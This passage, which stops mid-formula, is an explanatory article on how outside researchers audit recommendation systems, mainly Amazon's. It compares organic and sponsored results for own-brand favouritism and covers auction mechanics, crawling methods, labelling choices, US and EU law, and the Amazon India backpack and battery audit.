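# Auditing recommendation systems by comparing organic and sponsored results

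## How platforms fill organic and sponsored slots, and how outsiders audit them

A recommendation system is software that chooses which items to show a person, such as the next video, an account to follow or other products on a shop's page. Many commercial platforms run two of these systems side by side. One chooses organic results, which fill unpaid slots and are usually based on what people viewed, clicked or bought before. The other chooses sponsored results, which fill advertising slots, normally through an auction among sellers. Researchers outside the company can collect both kinds of results for the same product page, search or account and compare them. This is called a paired audit, and it is most often used to test whether a marketplace gives its own products better placement than other sellers' products.

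Most of the public evidence is about Amazon, which took in $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Faces Billions in Penalties From Potential FTC Ad Suit* (2026). That figure includes video and display ads as well as the sponsored listings in its shop.

### A product page and a search page

*When the Umpire is also a Player* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) audited amazon.in, Amazon's Indian site. The page for a backpack had one box with the price, the seller and the purchase button, along with rows of other products, each called a related-item list. The rows "Customers who viewed this item also viewed" and "Customers who bought this item also bought" were organic, while "Sponsored products related to this item" was advertising. Each row was a slider that showed seven products at a time on the researchers' screen, with a button for the next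 seven. The order of the rows varied, and ads often appeared between the organic recommendations. In a survey the paper cites, half of the more than 2,000 Amazon customers did not realise that product pages carried advertising.

A search page starts from a query instead of a product. When a shopper types "backpack", Amazon returns a ranked list of products alongside ads that sellers bought by bidding on keywords.

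### Filling the organic slots

The "also viewed" row is based on browsing sessions. When shoppers open two backpacks in the same session, that is weak evidence that the two are substitutes, and products that share many sessions with the backpack on the page go into its list. Raw counts would fill every list with bestsellers, since people open bestsellers alongside everything. A standard correction divides the number of shared sessions by the square root of the product of the two items' own session counts. Suppose 1,000 sessions include backpack A, and that 200 of them also include backpack B while another 200 include a very popular water bottle. If B appears in 400 sessions overall and the bottle in 40,000, B scores 200/√(1,000 × 400), or about 0.32, and the bottle scores 200/√(1,000 × 40,000), or about 0.03, so B gets the slot. These numbers only illustrate the principle, because Amazon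 keeps its own formula secret. Amazon does disclose in its *2026 Profiling Report Annex 1* (2026), a filing for the European Union, that it uses the products customers view, add to the cart or purchase.

Most of Amazon's sales come through search, according to *Amazon Search* (Sorokina and Cantú-Paz, 2016), a short account of the company's ranking methods. Amazon's engineers once ranked products with a few hand-tuned functions. By 2016 they used machine learning to rank products within each category, then blended those rankings for searches across the whole shop. Amazon (2026) has written that its early search results favoured items with many reviews, good reviews, high click rates and high purchase rates.

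A product that ranks high gets seen, so it collects the clicks and reviews that keep it high. Amazon gives this as a reason for introducing ads. In its example, established USB cables filled the top of the results, and newer portable chargers could not rank near them until their makers advertised. Amazon has an interest in defending its advertising business, but the mechanism is real, so an organic ranking partly reflects which products ranked well earlier.

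### Position bias

People tend to click the first result regardless of its merits, a tendency researchers call position bias. The classic case is older than the web. American Airlines launched SABRE, a computerised reservation system, in 1960, and by the mid-1970s travel agents were using its terminals to book seats on most airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that American's staff noticed users tended to choose the first flight on the screen even when it was not the best match for their query. The staff then began choosing sorting criteria that favoured American's own flights, a practice they called "screen science". Agents and competitors complained that the top result was often an American flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. Robert Crandall, the airline's president, told Congress that preferential display was the competitive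 reason for having built the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, ordered reservation systems to disclose their sorting criteria to anyone who asked.

SABRE combined users' habit of choosing the top results with self-preferencing, which means that a platform treats its own products better than comparable products from others. Even without self-preferencing, a product that lands in the first slot by luck will gain clicks because of this habit.

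An auditor who only counts how often a product appears misses the effect of its position. Dash and colleagues estimated exposure, the attention an item receives given where and how often it appears, by giving each slider of seven products half the weight of the one before it. A product in the third slider thus got a quarter of the weight of one in the first. The halving is an assumption that only Amazon has the click data to check.

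### Filling the sponsored slots

Sellers bid for advertising slots by naming the most they would pay for a click. In a plain second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays just enough to beat the runner-up. In an example from Amazon's training material, three sellers bid $0.75, $0.60 and $0.45, and the first wins and pays about $0.61 (Morton, 2026, *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges*, citing court papers). This rule lets sellers bid what a click is worth to them, because a high bid does not by itself raise the price.

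Amazon's actual auction also counts relevance, meaning the company's prediction of how likely a shopper is to engage with the ad. Hundreds of thousands of ads may compete for a single search. Amazon drops the less relevant ones until fewer than a thousand remain, then ranks those on relevance and bid together. The company has not published the formula, but multiplying the two is a common method, and it changes the result of the example. If the three sellers have relevance scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, their totals are 0.30, 0.48 and 0.27, so the seller who bid 60 cents wins. That seller pays about 38 cents, just above the 37.5 cents (0.30 divided by 0.8) that would have tied with the runner-up. By Amazon's account, about 92% of the Sponsored Products ads it selected in 2024 did not have the highest bid. Walmart runs a similar auction. Walmart Connect's *Advanced second-price auction for Walmart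 Search advertising* lists a product's past performance in the shop among the things that make an ad relevant.

After the ranking, Amazon now calculates a "soft reserve", its estimate of what the slot is worth. If the soft reserve is higher than the auction price, the winner pays the soft reserve, up to the full bid. In the example, a soft reserve of 50 cents raises the winner's price from 38 cents to 50, and one of 70 cents raises it to the full 60-cent bid.

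On 31 August 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 22 states sued Amazon, alleging that it kept describing a second-price auction to advertisers while charging Sponsored Products winners their own bid close to 80% of the time. That share was 4% in the autumn of 2020, according to internal reports summarised in PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon* (2026). Amazon responds that reserve prices are common in the industry and that no advertiser pays more than its bid. The case is pending, but it already makes the plain second-price description in older audit papers out of date.

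For an audit of which products appear, the ranking matters more than the price. According to an internal Amazon document that Morton quotes, reserve prices don't change the allocation of ads, although higher prices could eventually drive some bidders away. Relevance scoring has a more direct effect because it brings predicted shopper behaviour into the sponsored list, so comparing the organic and sponsored lists doesn't cleanly separate the influence of behaviour from that of money.

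### One company in several roles

Amazon owns its marketplace and sets the rules. It also sells goods there, directly in most countries and through joint ventures in India, where the law bars it from selling on its own marketplace. It charges other sellers to store and ship their goods, and it sells them advertising. Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) describe these overlapping roles in *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* and note that only Amazon sells the products of its own brands, such as AmazonBasics and Solimo. These are called own-brand or private-label products, and products of any brand Amazon does not own are called third-party products. The 2021 audit reported about 158,000 own-brand products under 45 brands, a count that Amazon had given to a US House subcommittee.

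Ads in such a shop can compete with the content around them, unlike much advertising elsewhere, such as a hotel ad beside a newspaper article about Lisbon. A backpack ad on another backpack's page invites the shopper to buy a different backpack and takes space that could have gone to an organic recommendation. Any sale from the ad also counts as engagement, which may then lift the advertised product in the organic rankings. Sellers who do not advertise can therefore lose out in both sponsored and organic slots.

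Amazon decides who gets its advertising space and also has its own products to advertise. It may know what rivals bid, as Dash and colleagues point out, and it can set slots aside for itself. When the House subcommittee asked about this in 2019, Amazon replied that it weighs many factors, including the shopper's query and device, and that it gives up the advertising fee whenever it uses the space for its own brands. The reply left unclear whether own-brand ads go through the auction and who, if anyone, pays for them.

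None of this proves harm, and supermarkets also give their own brands good shelf space. A platform that profits from its own goods may have reason to improve them and cut their prices, and economists disagree about whether those benefits outweigh any harm. But Amazon has the motive and the means to favour itself, and sellers cannot see whether it does.

### Five ways to audit from outside

A black-box audit studies a system through its inputs and outputs, without access to its code or internal records. The method descends from audit studies that US government economists devised in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a typical later version, researchers send employers pairs of equivalent résumés that differ only in whether the applicant's name suggests a white or a Black person, and count the replies. Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the method to online platforms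 and described five designs, including the code audit, which is not a black-box audit because it examines the system's code.

- Code audit: researchers obtain the platform's program and examine it directly.
- User survey: researchers ask ordinary users what the platform showed them, or ask them to share their searches and results.
- Scraping: a program requests pages from the platform again and again and saves what comes back.
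- Test accounts, or "sock puppets": programs pose as users with chosen characteristics and record what each one gets.
- Recruited users: researchers pay or persuade real people to carry out set tasks on the platform and hand over the results.

Audits of source code are rare. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm-auditing studies, only one of which had inspected source code. They audited the recommendation code that X, the social network, has made public and found 13 points where the live system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. Even with the complete code, auditors could conclude little without the data it processes, since an algorithm may behave badly only on particular data.

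The other designs involve trade-offs between control, cost and legal risk. Surveys suffer from respondents' poor memory and unrepresentative samples. Test accounts let the researcher vary one trait at a time, but they feed the platform false information, and in 2014 Sandvig and colleagues thought that both test accounts and scraping could violate US computer-crime law. They considered recruiting users the most promising design, though expensive. The Amazon India audit used scraping, which is cheap to run on a large scale and captures public pages much as a shopper would see them. But the researcher assigns nothing at random, so a pattern in the scraped pages can have many causes. Bekavac and Mayer write that black-box methods in general can show how a system behaves but not why.

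### Why auditors pair the lists

A résumé study compares two applicants who differ only in name, but a scraped product page has no such built-in comparison. If Amazon's own-brand products fill 12.5% of the sponsored slots on its backpack pages, that figure alone can't show whether the share is too high, because those backpacks might be cheap and popular enough to deserve the slots.

An absolute standard would help auditors, but Sandvig and colleagues observe that algorithms have no equivalent of the agreed accounting rules used in financial audits. In their 2024 paper, Dash and colleagues go further and doubt that a neutral design always exists to compare with. For instance, showing how many ratings a seller has collected favours large sellers, but hiding the number deprives shoppers of useful information.

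Pairing replaces the missing standard with a second list from the same shop. If own brands hold 4% of the organic slots on those backpack pages and 12.5% of the sponsored ones, the disparity is 8.5 percentage points, or a ratio of about three to one. A disparity is a measured difference in how often or how prominently two groups of products appear, whatever its cause. The auditor treats the organic list as neutral and uses it as the reference list. Because both lists come from the same pages, at the same time and through the same account, the season, the shopper's history and the range of backpacks on sale cannot easily explain the gap. Comparing two shops rules out fewer of these explanations. Tech Policy Press' *Auditing Amazon Recommender Systems* covers an audit that collected "Other customers also bought" lists from Amazon.fr and from Fnac, a French bookseller, and any difference between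 those lists could come from different customers or different stock.

One of the two assumptions behind a paired comparison is that the reference list is fair. Dash and colleagues assumed this in their Amazon India audit, reasoning that organic recommendations come from shoppers' natural browsing. They found that the sponsored lists favoured Amazon's brands more than the organic lists did. If Amazon's own products already have an undeserved advantage in the organic list, the comparison will understate the favouritism or miss it.

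The other assumption is that the two lists differ only in the way under study. This is doubtful for sponsored slots, because a product has to be advertised to appear in one. Suppose there are 100 equally popular backpacks, four of them Amazon's. Amazon advertises all four, and the makers of the other 96 advertise only 28. An auction that ignored brand would draw on 32 eligible backpacks and give Amazon's four 12.5% of the slots on average, the same share that looked suspicious next to 4%.

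## Collecting paired lists from a live platform

A crawler is a program that opens web pages, saves parts of them and follows their links to further pages. Dash and colleagues wrote one for their Amazon India audit that controlled an ordinary Firefox browser, so the pages loaded much as they would for a shopper. The crawler recorded about 433,000 organic recommendations and 631,000 sponsored ones.

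### Crawling outward from one product

The auditor first decides how much of the shop to cover. Fashion and electronics, two of Amazon's broad categories, contain so many unlike products that an average across them would mean little. Dash and colleagues chose backpacks and batteries instead. Amazon sells its own brands in both, and both are small enough for a crawler to reach most of the products that compete with each other. The crawl then works like this:

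1. Put one product, called the seed, in a queue.
2. Open the page of the first product in the queue and save its organic list and its sponsored list, with the position of each item. Save the product's brand, rating, number of reviews and seller too.
3. Add every recommended product to the end of the queue, unless it belongs to another category or has been there before.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the queue is empty.

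The crawler opens each page only once because the ads can change each time the page loads. If it opened a page three times, it could collect three sets of ads, and the products in them would look more heavily promoted than they are.

On amazon.in, this procedure found 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries. The average backpack page supplied about 35 organic and 53 sponsored recommendations, and the average battery page supplied about 11 organic and 10 sponsored.

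A crawl of this kind finds a product only if a chain of recommendations leads to it from the seed. Suppose the seed is backpack A, whose lists contain B and C. B's lists contain A and D, and the lists of C and D lead back to B. The crawl ends after four products. If backpack E recommends A but no page recommends E, the crawl never reaches E. It also misses F and G if they recommend only each other. New products are the most likely to be missed this way, since they have few browsing sessions and their makers may not advertise. Dash and colleagues therefore describe their data as the whole set of items "or at least a large connected component" of it.

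It helps to follow both organic and sponsored lists, because a crawler that followed only the sponsored ones would have missed more than half of the third-party products in the two categories.

The effect of the missing products depends on the measure. They fill no slots on the pages that the crawler visited, so a figure such as "own brands fill 12.5% of sponsored slots" would change only through the slots on their own unvisited pages. The average number of recommendations per product is less reliable. Every missing product would have counted as zero, so the average is too high for whichever group has more products missing, probably third-party products. A second crawl from an unrelated seed is a simple check. If it finds a very different set of products, the starting point shaped the sample.

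### Crawling from a list of searches

An audit of search results starts with choosing queries. The fullest account of how to do this is *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results*, from a 2021 investigation by The Markup, a US news organisation. The reporters typed each letter of the alphabet and the numbers 0 to 19 into two retailers' search bars and saved the suggestions. They added the 300 most popular searches in each of several categories, from data Amazon provides to its sellers. After removing duplicates, they ran all 11,342 queries on 21 January 2021.

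They then kept only the 3,492 searches, or 30.8%, whose first page contained at least one Amazon brand or a brand sold exclusively on Amazon. This filter suits a study of how Amazon ranks its products against competitors, since a page without any of its products offers no comparison. But it raises the apparent share of those products. If they fill 6% of the slots in the remaining searches, they fill just under 2% across the original list, assuming all pages are equally long.

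The next choice is how many pages of results to collect. The Markup saved only the first, which held up to 60 products in its main grid. According to the FTC, nearly 70% of shoppers never go past the first page. In *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024), Dash, Ghosh and colleagues wanted to know where each advertised product ranked organically, so they collected every page of results for 4,800 searches on Amazon's US, Indian, German and French sites.

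With the search box on its default setting, "All categories", Amazon never returned more than 306 organic results per search. Choosing a category first produced longer lists, so the researchers ran 50 queries that way in both the US and India, in four different weeks. These lists averaged about 715 organic results in the US and more than 5,300 in India. The researchers also ran another 1,000 queries once in each country on the default setting, to see what most shoppers would get.

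Some advertised products did not appear in the organic results, even at that depth. The researchers gave them a rank equal to the length of the list. A product missing from a list of 306 therefore counts as rank 306, although its real position might be 310 or 3,000. The same product would get a much worse rank on a longer list, so averages that include such products are hard to compare between countries.

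A search crawl samples what people look for rather than a whole category, and it misses products that rank poorly for the chosen queries even if they sell well through other routes. It also usually counts each query once, so a rare search weighs as much as a popular one.

### Keeping the conditions the same

Amazon can adjust its pages based on the shopper's history, location, delivery address and device, and the time of the visit. An auditor who lets these vary will mistake differences between visits for differences between products.

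Dash and colleagues used one account, one internet address and one time period for the backpack and battery crawls. The account had Prime, Amazon's paid membership. For the four-country searches, they used private browser windows and kept the delivery address constant. The Markup's program searched without logging in and sent every request through internet addresses in Washington, D.C. Location can affect results even for ordinary products, since the groceries shown may depend on the stock of the nearest Whole Foods, a supermarket chain that Amazon owns.

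A clean browser and a logged-in account both have drawbacks. Amazon shows generally popular items to a browser with no history, so The Markup's results do not describe what a regular customer or a Prime member would have seen. They also cover only desktop computers and one city. A logged-in account gets the pages that a member gets, but the crawl gives it an unrealistic history, which by the end of the backpack crawl included more than 10,000 backpack pages. The organic and sponsored lists share that history, so it can produce a gap between them only if the two systems respond to it differently, which they might.

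In *Beyond the Checkbox*, a review of research on social media audits, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) report that such choices as account settings or session length can alter an audit's conclusions. An auditor with enough time can run the crawl under two or three sets of conditions. If the gap between the lists is similar each time, the choice of conditions matters less.

### Measuring the noise that remains

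Two visits under the same conditions can produce different pages. Sellers change their bids, advertising budgets run out during the day, and platforms test new designs on some of their visitors. An auditor needs to know how much pages vary between such visits before interpreting a difference between the organic and sponsored lists.

Repeating the crawl shows how much the results vary over time, and the interval should suit what the auditor is measuring. The 2024 search audit took its four snapshots in different weeks, which can catch slow changes but not hourly ones. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) repeated each search on Amazon.com every three hours, because the sponsored products change as different advertisers win the auctions. It made more than 19,000 requests a day between April 2024 and April 2025, which implies about 2,400 search terms.

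Repeated snapshots mix random variation with real change. To separate them, the auditor can set up two browsers with the same settings, location and history, and have both request the same page at once. Any difference between the two pages is noise, since the sessions are identical.

Suppose twin sessions each get 20 sponsored products for the search "backpack", and 14 of them are the same. The two lists contain 26 different products in total, so their overlap is 14/26, or 0.54. This measure, called the Jaccard index, is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. A third browser, with a history of buying hiking gear, makes the same search at the same moment and shares only 10 products with the first, for an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. Without the twin sessions, an auditor might attribute the whole drop from 1 to 0.33 to the shopping history. But the overlap is only 0.54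 even between the twins, so the history can account only for the drop from 0.54 to 0.33.

The same test applies to the share of own-brand products in a paired audit. If that share usually differs by two percentage points between twin sponsored lists and by half a point between twin organic lists, a gap of 8.5 points between sponsored and organic lists is much larger than the noise, but a gap of two points might be noise alone. The auditor has to test the two kinds of list separately, because auctions can make sponsored lists much less stable than organic ones.

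Repeating the whole crawl also guards against treating related recommendations as independent evidence. In a crawl with half a million sponsored recommendations, one advertiser's campaign may account for hundreds. If that advertiser's budget runs out at noon, its products vanish from all those pages together. The backpack and battery data come from a single collection session. Statistical tests that compare products within one session can show that a gap is larger than the usual variation among products, but not how much the gap would change if the crawl ran again the next week.

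### Labelling the slots

After the crawl, the auditor sorts every slot into organic or sponsored. Most are easy to sort because Amazon labels ads "sponsored". In The Markup's data, products labeled "featured from our brands" were harder to classify. Shoppers saw no "sponsored" label on them, but the page's source code gave them the same marker as ads. They also appeared in the grid labeled as search results in the code. Amazon told The Markup that they were "merchandising placements", which Amazon considers neither advertisements nor search results.

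The Markup counted these products as organic because it went by what shoppers could see. Dash and colleagues treated the same kind of label as sponsored when they described a search for baby wipes in their 2024 paper. Either choice is defensible, but it can decide the result of a paired comparison. For example, a page might have 40 organic slots, two of them with own-brand products, ten sponsored slots, one of them own-brand, and one more slot with a "featured" own-brand product. If the featured product counts as organic, own brands hold 7.3% of organic slots and 10% of sponsored ones, and the disparity looks small. If it counts as sponsored, the shares are 5% and 18.2%, and own brands appear to get more than three times their organic share. An auditor can make this choice visible by giving such slots their own category or by publishing the result both ways.

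A product can appear on the same page in both a sponsored slot and an organic one. The 2024 search audit kept both appearances because it used the organic results to judge the sponsored ones. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) coded such products as sponsored. This did little harm because they were studying which products people choose, but a paired audit that did the same would remove those products from the organic list it uses for comparison.

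### Labelling the brands

The auditor also needs to know which products belong to the platform, and The Markup could not find a public list of them. Brand names are a poor guide, because many people would recognise Amazon Basics as Amazon's but far fewer would recognise Solimo, Goodthreads or Lark & Ro. Of the Amazon brands and exclusives in The Markup's searches, 37.4% had neither a disclosure nor a widely known Amazon name. The Markup found the words "Amazon brand" for only 23% of the Amazon-owned products in its sample, although an Amazon spokesperson said the company identifies its brands on their product pages.

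So the reporters built a catalogue from three sources. For each query, they saved the results of the "our brands" filter, which Amazon offers on many search pages. They then found an undocumented interface, meant for Amazon's own software, that returned all the "our brands" products for a given search, and ran all 11,342 queries through it. Neither source included Amazon's electronic devices, such as Kindle readers and Ring doorbells, so they took those from the bestseller list for Amazon devices. Together, the sources yielded 137,428 different products.

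The filter alone would have been inadequate, because it listed only 70.3% of the products that Amazon had tagged "featured from our brands" on the search pages. The reporters knew that the combined catalogue was incomplete too, since it contained fewer than the roughly 158,000 products Amazon had reported to Congress. However, the two counts do not measure quite the same thing, because The Markup included brands that other companies own but sell only on Amazon, which are not strictly own-brand products. An audit that counts them tests the broader question of whether Amazon favours products in which it has a special interest.

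Labelling errors can make an audit understate or overstate how much Amazon favours its own brands. If the auditor mislabels own-brand products as third-party at random, the two groups look more alike, which understates any favouritism. But if the auditor recognises own-brand products only by a label that appears when Amazon promotes them, the unpromoted ones end up in the third-party group, and the own-brand group looks more heavily promoted than it is.

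Such errors matter more when a group is small. Amazon's products made up about 0.3% of the batteries in the Indian data, or about 16 of 5,352, so missing one would remove about 6% of the group.

Some labels also go out of date. The Markup had to open 125,769 product pages to find out who sold and shipped each product. A technical problem delayed this until two to four weeks after the searches, and by then 3.9% of the products were unavailable or gone. To see how much else might have changed, the reporters reopened a random 2,500 of the pages in May, about 12 weeks after the first visit. Among the 2,103 that still showed a default seller, 16.1% had a different one. Most of those changes were from one outside seller to another, and fewer than 5% of the products switched between Amazon and an outside seller. The delay therefore probably had little effect on The Markup's categories, and it could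 not affect a product's brand. A similar delay would be far more harmful for ads or prices, so it's safer to save everything about a product in the same run.

### Collecting through shoppers' own browsers

A crawler collects the results a platform shows to a shopper with no history or a very unusual one. The alternative is to recruit real shoppers and record what their browsers show them. *Rally and WebScience* (2022) argues for this approach, which captures participants' online experience from their own perspective and lets researchers intervene as well as observe.

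Webmunk is an open-source tool for such studies. It is an extension for the Chrome browser, similar in form to an ad blocker. Farronato, Fradkin and Karr (2024), in *Webmunk*, explain that it can record the addresses and contents of pages, clicks and scrolling, and can also change what a page displays. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay used both abilities in an experiment that hid Amazon's brands from some participants. (Fradkin became an Amazon employee in August 2025, after the researchers had completed the work.)

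The extension has clear advantages for collecting lists. It logged the products on each participant's Amazon pages, their positions, and the clicks and purchases that followed. Researchers using a crawler have to guess how much attention each slot receives, as Dash and colleagues did with their sliders, while Webmunk's data include what people clicked. Because each list reflects a participant's real history, the study also captures personalisation.

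Collecting data through a browser extension also raises privacy problems that a crawler doesn't. Participants gave explicit consent in a survey before enrolling and had to use a computer they didn't share with others in their household, which kept other people's shopping out of the data. The extension removed card numbers and delivery addresses before storing anything. On rival shops such as Walmart.com, it saved only the page's URL.

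The sample is a further cost. Webmunk does not work on phones or tablets, so the study admitted only people who shopped mainly on a computer, used Chrome and bought from Amazon at least two or three times a month. Only a little over half of the people who applied met the first condition. The researchers recruited US adults through Facebook ads between June and October 2023 and paid them in gift cards: $15 for a set of initial tasks and $15 for completing the study, with a chance of winning more at each stage. Many dropped out along the way:

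| Stage | People | Share of those who consented |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and consented | 2,879 | 100% |
| Installed the extension | 2,063 | 71.7% |
| Completed the shopping tasks | 1,579 | 54.8% |
| Finished all the initial tasks | 1,255 | 43.6% |
| Finished the study after eight weeks | 903 | 31.4% |

More than 14,000 people had started the eligibility survey, so about 6% reached the end. The average age stayed close to 44 throughout, but the share of women rose from 76% to 81%. Among those who completed the shopping tasks, 38.6% had a graduate degree. Drop-outs did not differ between the experiment's groups, which protects comparisons between them. But the people who remained were not necessarily typical of Amazon's customers, and an audit reporting what "shoppers" see would have to allow for that.

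A crawler can visit 10,000 backpack pages in a single run, while an extension also has the limit of recording only the pages its users open. Most of those pages will be popular, and two participants rarely open the same page at the same moment. Auditors can still pair the organic and sponsored lists within each page view, but they need a crawler to study obscure products.

### The law in the United States

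In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues were worried about a computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A company that sues under it must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and so obtained information from a protected computer. The access must also have caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

The most recent major ruling came in a case brought by Amazon itself, which sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser. Comet has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user, including while the user is logged in. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site, and Amazon alleged that Comet did neither. A district judge ordered Perplexity to stop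 in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order on 4 August.

The appeals court's reasoning depended on whose computer contacted Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for the browser. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accessed Amazon, with the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity under the federal law or its Californian equivalent. Amazon sought further review, which the court denied on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

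The ruling probably helps studies that collect data through volunteers' browsers, because there too the traffic runs between the volunteer's computer and the shop. It helps much less with a crawler on a university's server. The court left open the possibility that a company could be liable if its own machines communicated directly with the site, as an ordinary crawler does.

The same court's 2016 decision in Facebook's case against Power Ventures still matters for crawlers. The Ninth Circuit held that a platform may withdraw an outsider's permission to use its systems, even if users have shared their passwords. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), access that continues after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorised. A research team that keeps crawling after receiving such a letter is therefore taking a serious risk. Crawling from a logged-in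 account also looks legally riskier than crawling public pages, given what Amazon's terms demand of AI agents.

The August ruling did not resolve the contract questions. The judges wrote in a footnote that it "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms of service, as the law blogger Eric Goldman quotes in his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Amazon could still try to sue users or close their accounts. The court also limited its holding to the facts before it, and the case, still at an early stage, now returns to the lower court. Volunteers who install a research extension take on some of that uncertainty, and researchers ought to explain this in the consent form.

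### Access through European regulation

Legislators can also require platforms to hand over data. *Rally and WebScience* noted in 2022 that the EU's new Digital Services Act included provisions on access for researchers, which are in Article 40. The Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and the audit reports go to the European Commission.

Those official audits differ greatly from the outside audits described here. Solarova and colleagues examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which appeared in late 2024. The auditors followed a financial auditing standard, under which they inspect documents, interview staff and check that controls exist. Solarova and colleagues argue that this approach suits static systems, such as accounting ledgers, and recommend adding tests that simulate users and record what the algorithm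 returns. The audits also concentrate on what the Act calls systemic risks, such as illegal content and threats to privacy, health or democratic debate, and a shop favouring its own batteries does not obviously count as one.

Independent collection would still be useful even with good access to a platform's data, because the platform's account may be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the reasons TikTok gives users for recommending a video. TikTok displayed the explanation "You commented on similar videos" on 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

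## The audit of related-item lists for batteries and backpacks on Amazon India

Sellers had complained for several years that Amazon's recommendations steered shoppers towards its own brands. Amazon was also replacing some organic recommendations with advertising. In March 2021, Dash and colleagues presented their audit at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness and accountability. They asked whether the sponsored lists favour Amazon's own-brand products more than the organic lists do. They knew of no earlier public audit of these recommendations.

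Nearly all of Amazon's own backpacks and batteries came from AmazonBasics, Solimo and Amazon Gear, which the researchers merged into a single brand called Amazon. The crawl produced the following data:

| | Backpacks | Batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 10,775 | 5,352 |
| Brands | 1,593 | 1,123 |
| Own-brand products | about 160 (1.5%) | 17 (0.3%) |
| Organic recommendations | 375,104 | 58,153 |
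| Sponsored recommendations | 576,349 | 54,377 |

### Turning the lists into networks

The researchers treated each set of recommendations as a network. Every product is a point, and an arrow runs from product A to product B if B appears in the list on A's page. *A Network-centric Framework for Auditing Recommendation Systems* (Dash, Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2019) had already used this idea to study the variety of film recommendations on IMDb, Google Play and Netflix's DVD service. Outsiders can use this method because it requires only the pages, not data on what users clicked.

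The Amazon audit built two networks for each category, one from the organic lists and one from the sponsored lists. Both contain the same products, so any difference between them lies in the arrows. Suppose a shop sells six batteries, A to F, and F is the shop's own brand. Each page has two organic and two sponsored recommendations, and the makers of D and E do not advertise:

| Page | Organic list | Sponsored list |
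|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | F, B |
| B | A, C | F, C |
| C | A, D | F, A |
| D | A, E | F, A |
| E | B, F | F, B |
| F | A, B | A, B |

In the organic network, only E's page leads to F. In the sponsored network, all five other pages do.

### Counting the pages that recommend a product

The simplest measure is a product's in-degree, the number of other pages that recommend it. Dash and colleagues call this its promotion. For product i, they write P_O(i) for its in-degree in the organic network and P_S(i) for its in-degree in the sponsored one. In the example, P_O(F) is 1 and P_S(F) is 5. The audit then compares the averages for own-brand and third-party products:

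| Average in-degree | Organic | Sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| Own-brand batteries | 46 | 520 |
| Third-party batteries | 11 | 9 |
| Own-brand backpacks | 45 | 164 |
| Third-party backpacks | 34 | 52 |

These averages depend on how long the lists are. The sponsored lists on backpack pages contained 1.54 times as many recommendations as the organic ones, so a product that kept the same share of the slots would gain 54% more links. That accounts for the whole rise for third-party backpacks, from 34 links to about 52. Amazon's backpacks would have risen from 45 to about 69, but they reached 164, 2.4 times the expected number. On battery pages, the sponsored lists were slightly shorter than the organic ones. At an unchanged share, Amazon's batteries would have averaged about 43 sponsored links, a twelfth of the 520 they received.

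Shares of slots avoid the problem of length and are easier to interpret. Amazon's 17 batteries had about 17 × 46 = 782 of the 58,153 organic recommendations and about 17 × 520 = 8,840 of the 54,377 sponsored ones. So Amazon's batteries, 0.3% of the total, held about 1.3% of the organic slots and about 16% of the sponsored ones. The same calculation for backpacks gives Amazon about 1.9% of the organic slots and 4.6% of the sponsored ones.

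Amazon's batteries already had four times as many organic slots as expected from their number. This might simply mean that shoppers like them, since a category of 5,352 batteries is bound to include many that hardly anyone looks at. The paired comparison excludes this initial advantage and measures only the change from 1.3% to 16%.

Amazon's batteries held about 8.6% of the organic and sponsored slots combined. Because most shoppers see both lists, this figure is closer to what a shopper saw on the page than the share in either list alone, although it gives every slot equal weight, however noticeable the slot is.

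The ads also reached more pages. In their 2024 paper, Dash and colleagues report that organic recommendations led to Amazon's batteries from about 15% of the category, while sponsored recommendations did so from almost half. If those figures refer to pages, a page whose organic list included any Amazon battery usually had just one, while pages that advertised Amazon batteries had more than three such ads on average. The average battery page had only about ten sponsored recommendations, so Amazon's products may have filled a third of the advertising on many of the pages where they were advertised.

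Of the 5,335 third-party batteries, 4,357 received no sponsored recommendations, while all but one of Amazon's 17 received some. The third-party average of 9 includes these zeros along with some products that had far more links. The gap between Amazon and third-party products is much smaller when the same team counts only advertised products.

### Measuring who reaches the top of a ranking

The researchers ranked the products in each network by centrality to see whether own-brand products occupy the very top positions, which average in-degree does not show. Measures of centrality include in-degree, closeness and eigenvector centrality. Closeness depends on how few steps separate a product from the rest. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links from well-connected products.

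They then scored each ranking with a measure called rKL. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, had designed it to detect whether a ranking puts members of some group, such as women, disproportionately high or low. It compares the group's share of the top 10, the top 20, the top 30 and so on with its share of the whole list:

rKL = (1/Z) × Σ D(P_i‖Q) / log₂ i, for i = 10, 20, 30, …

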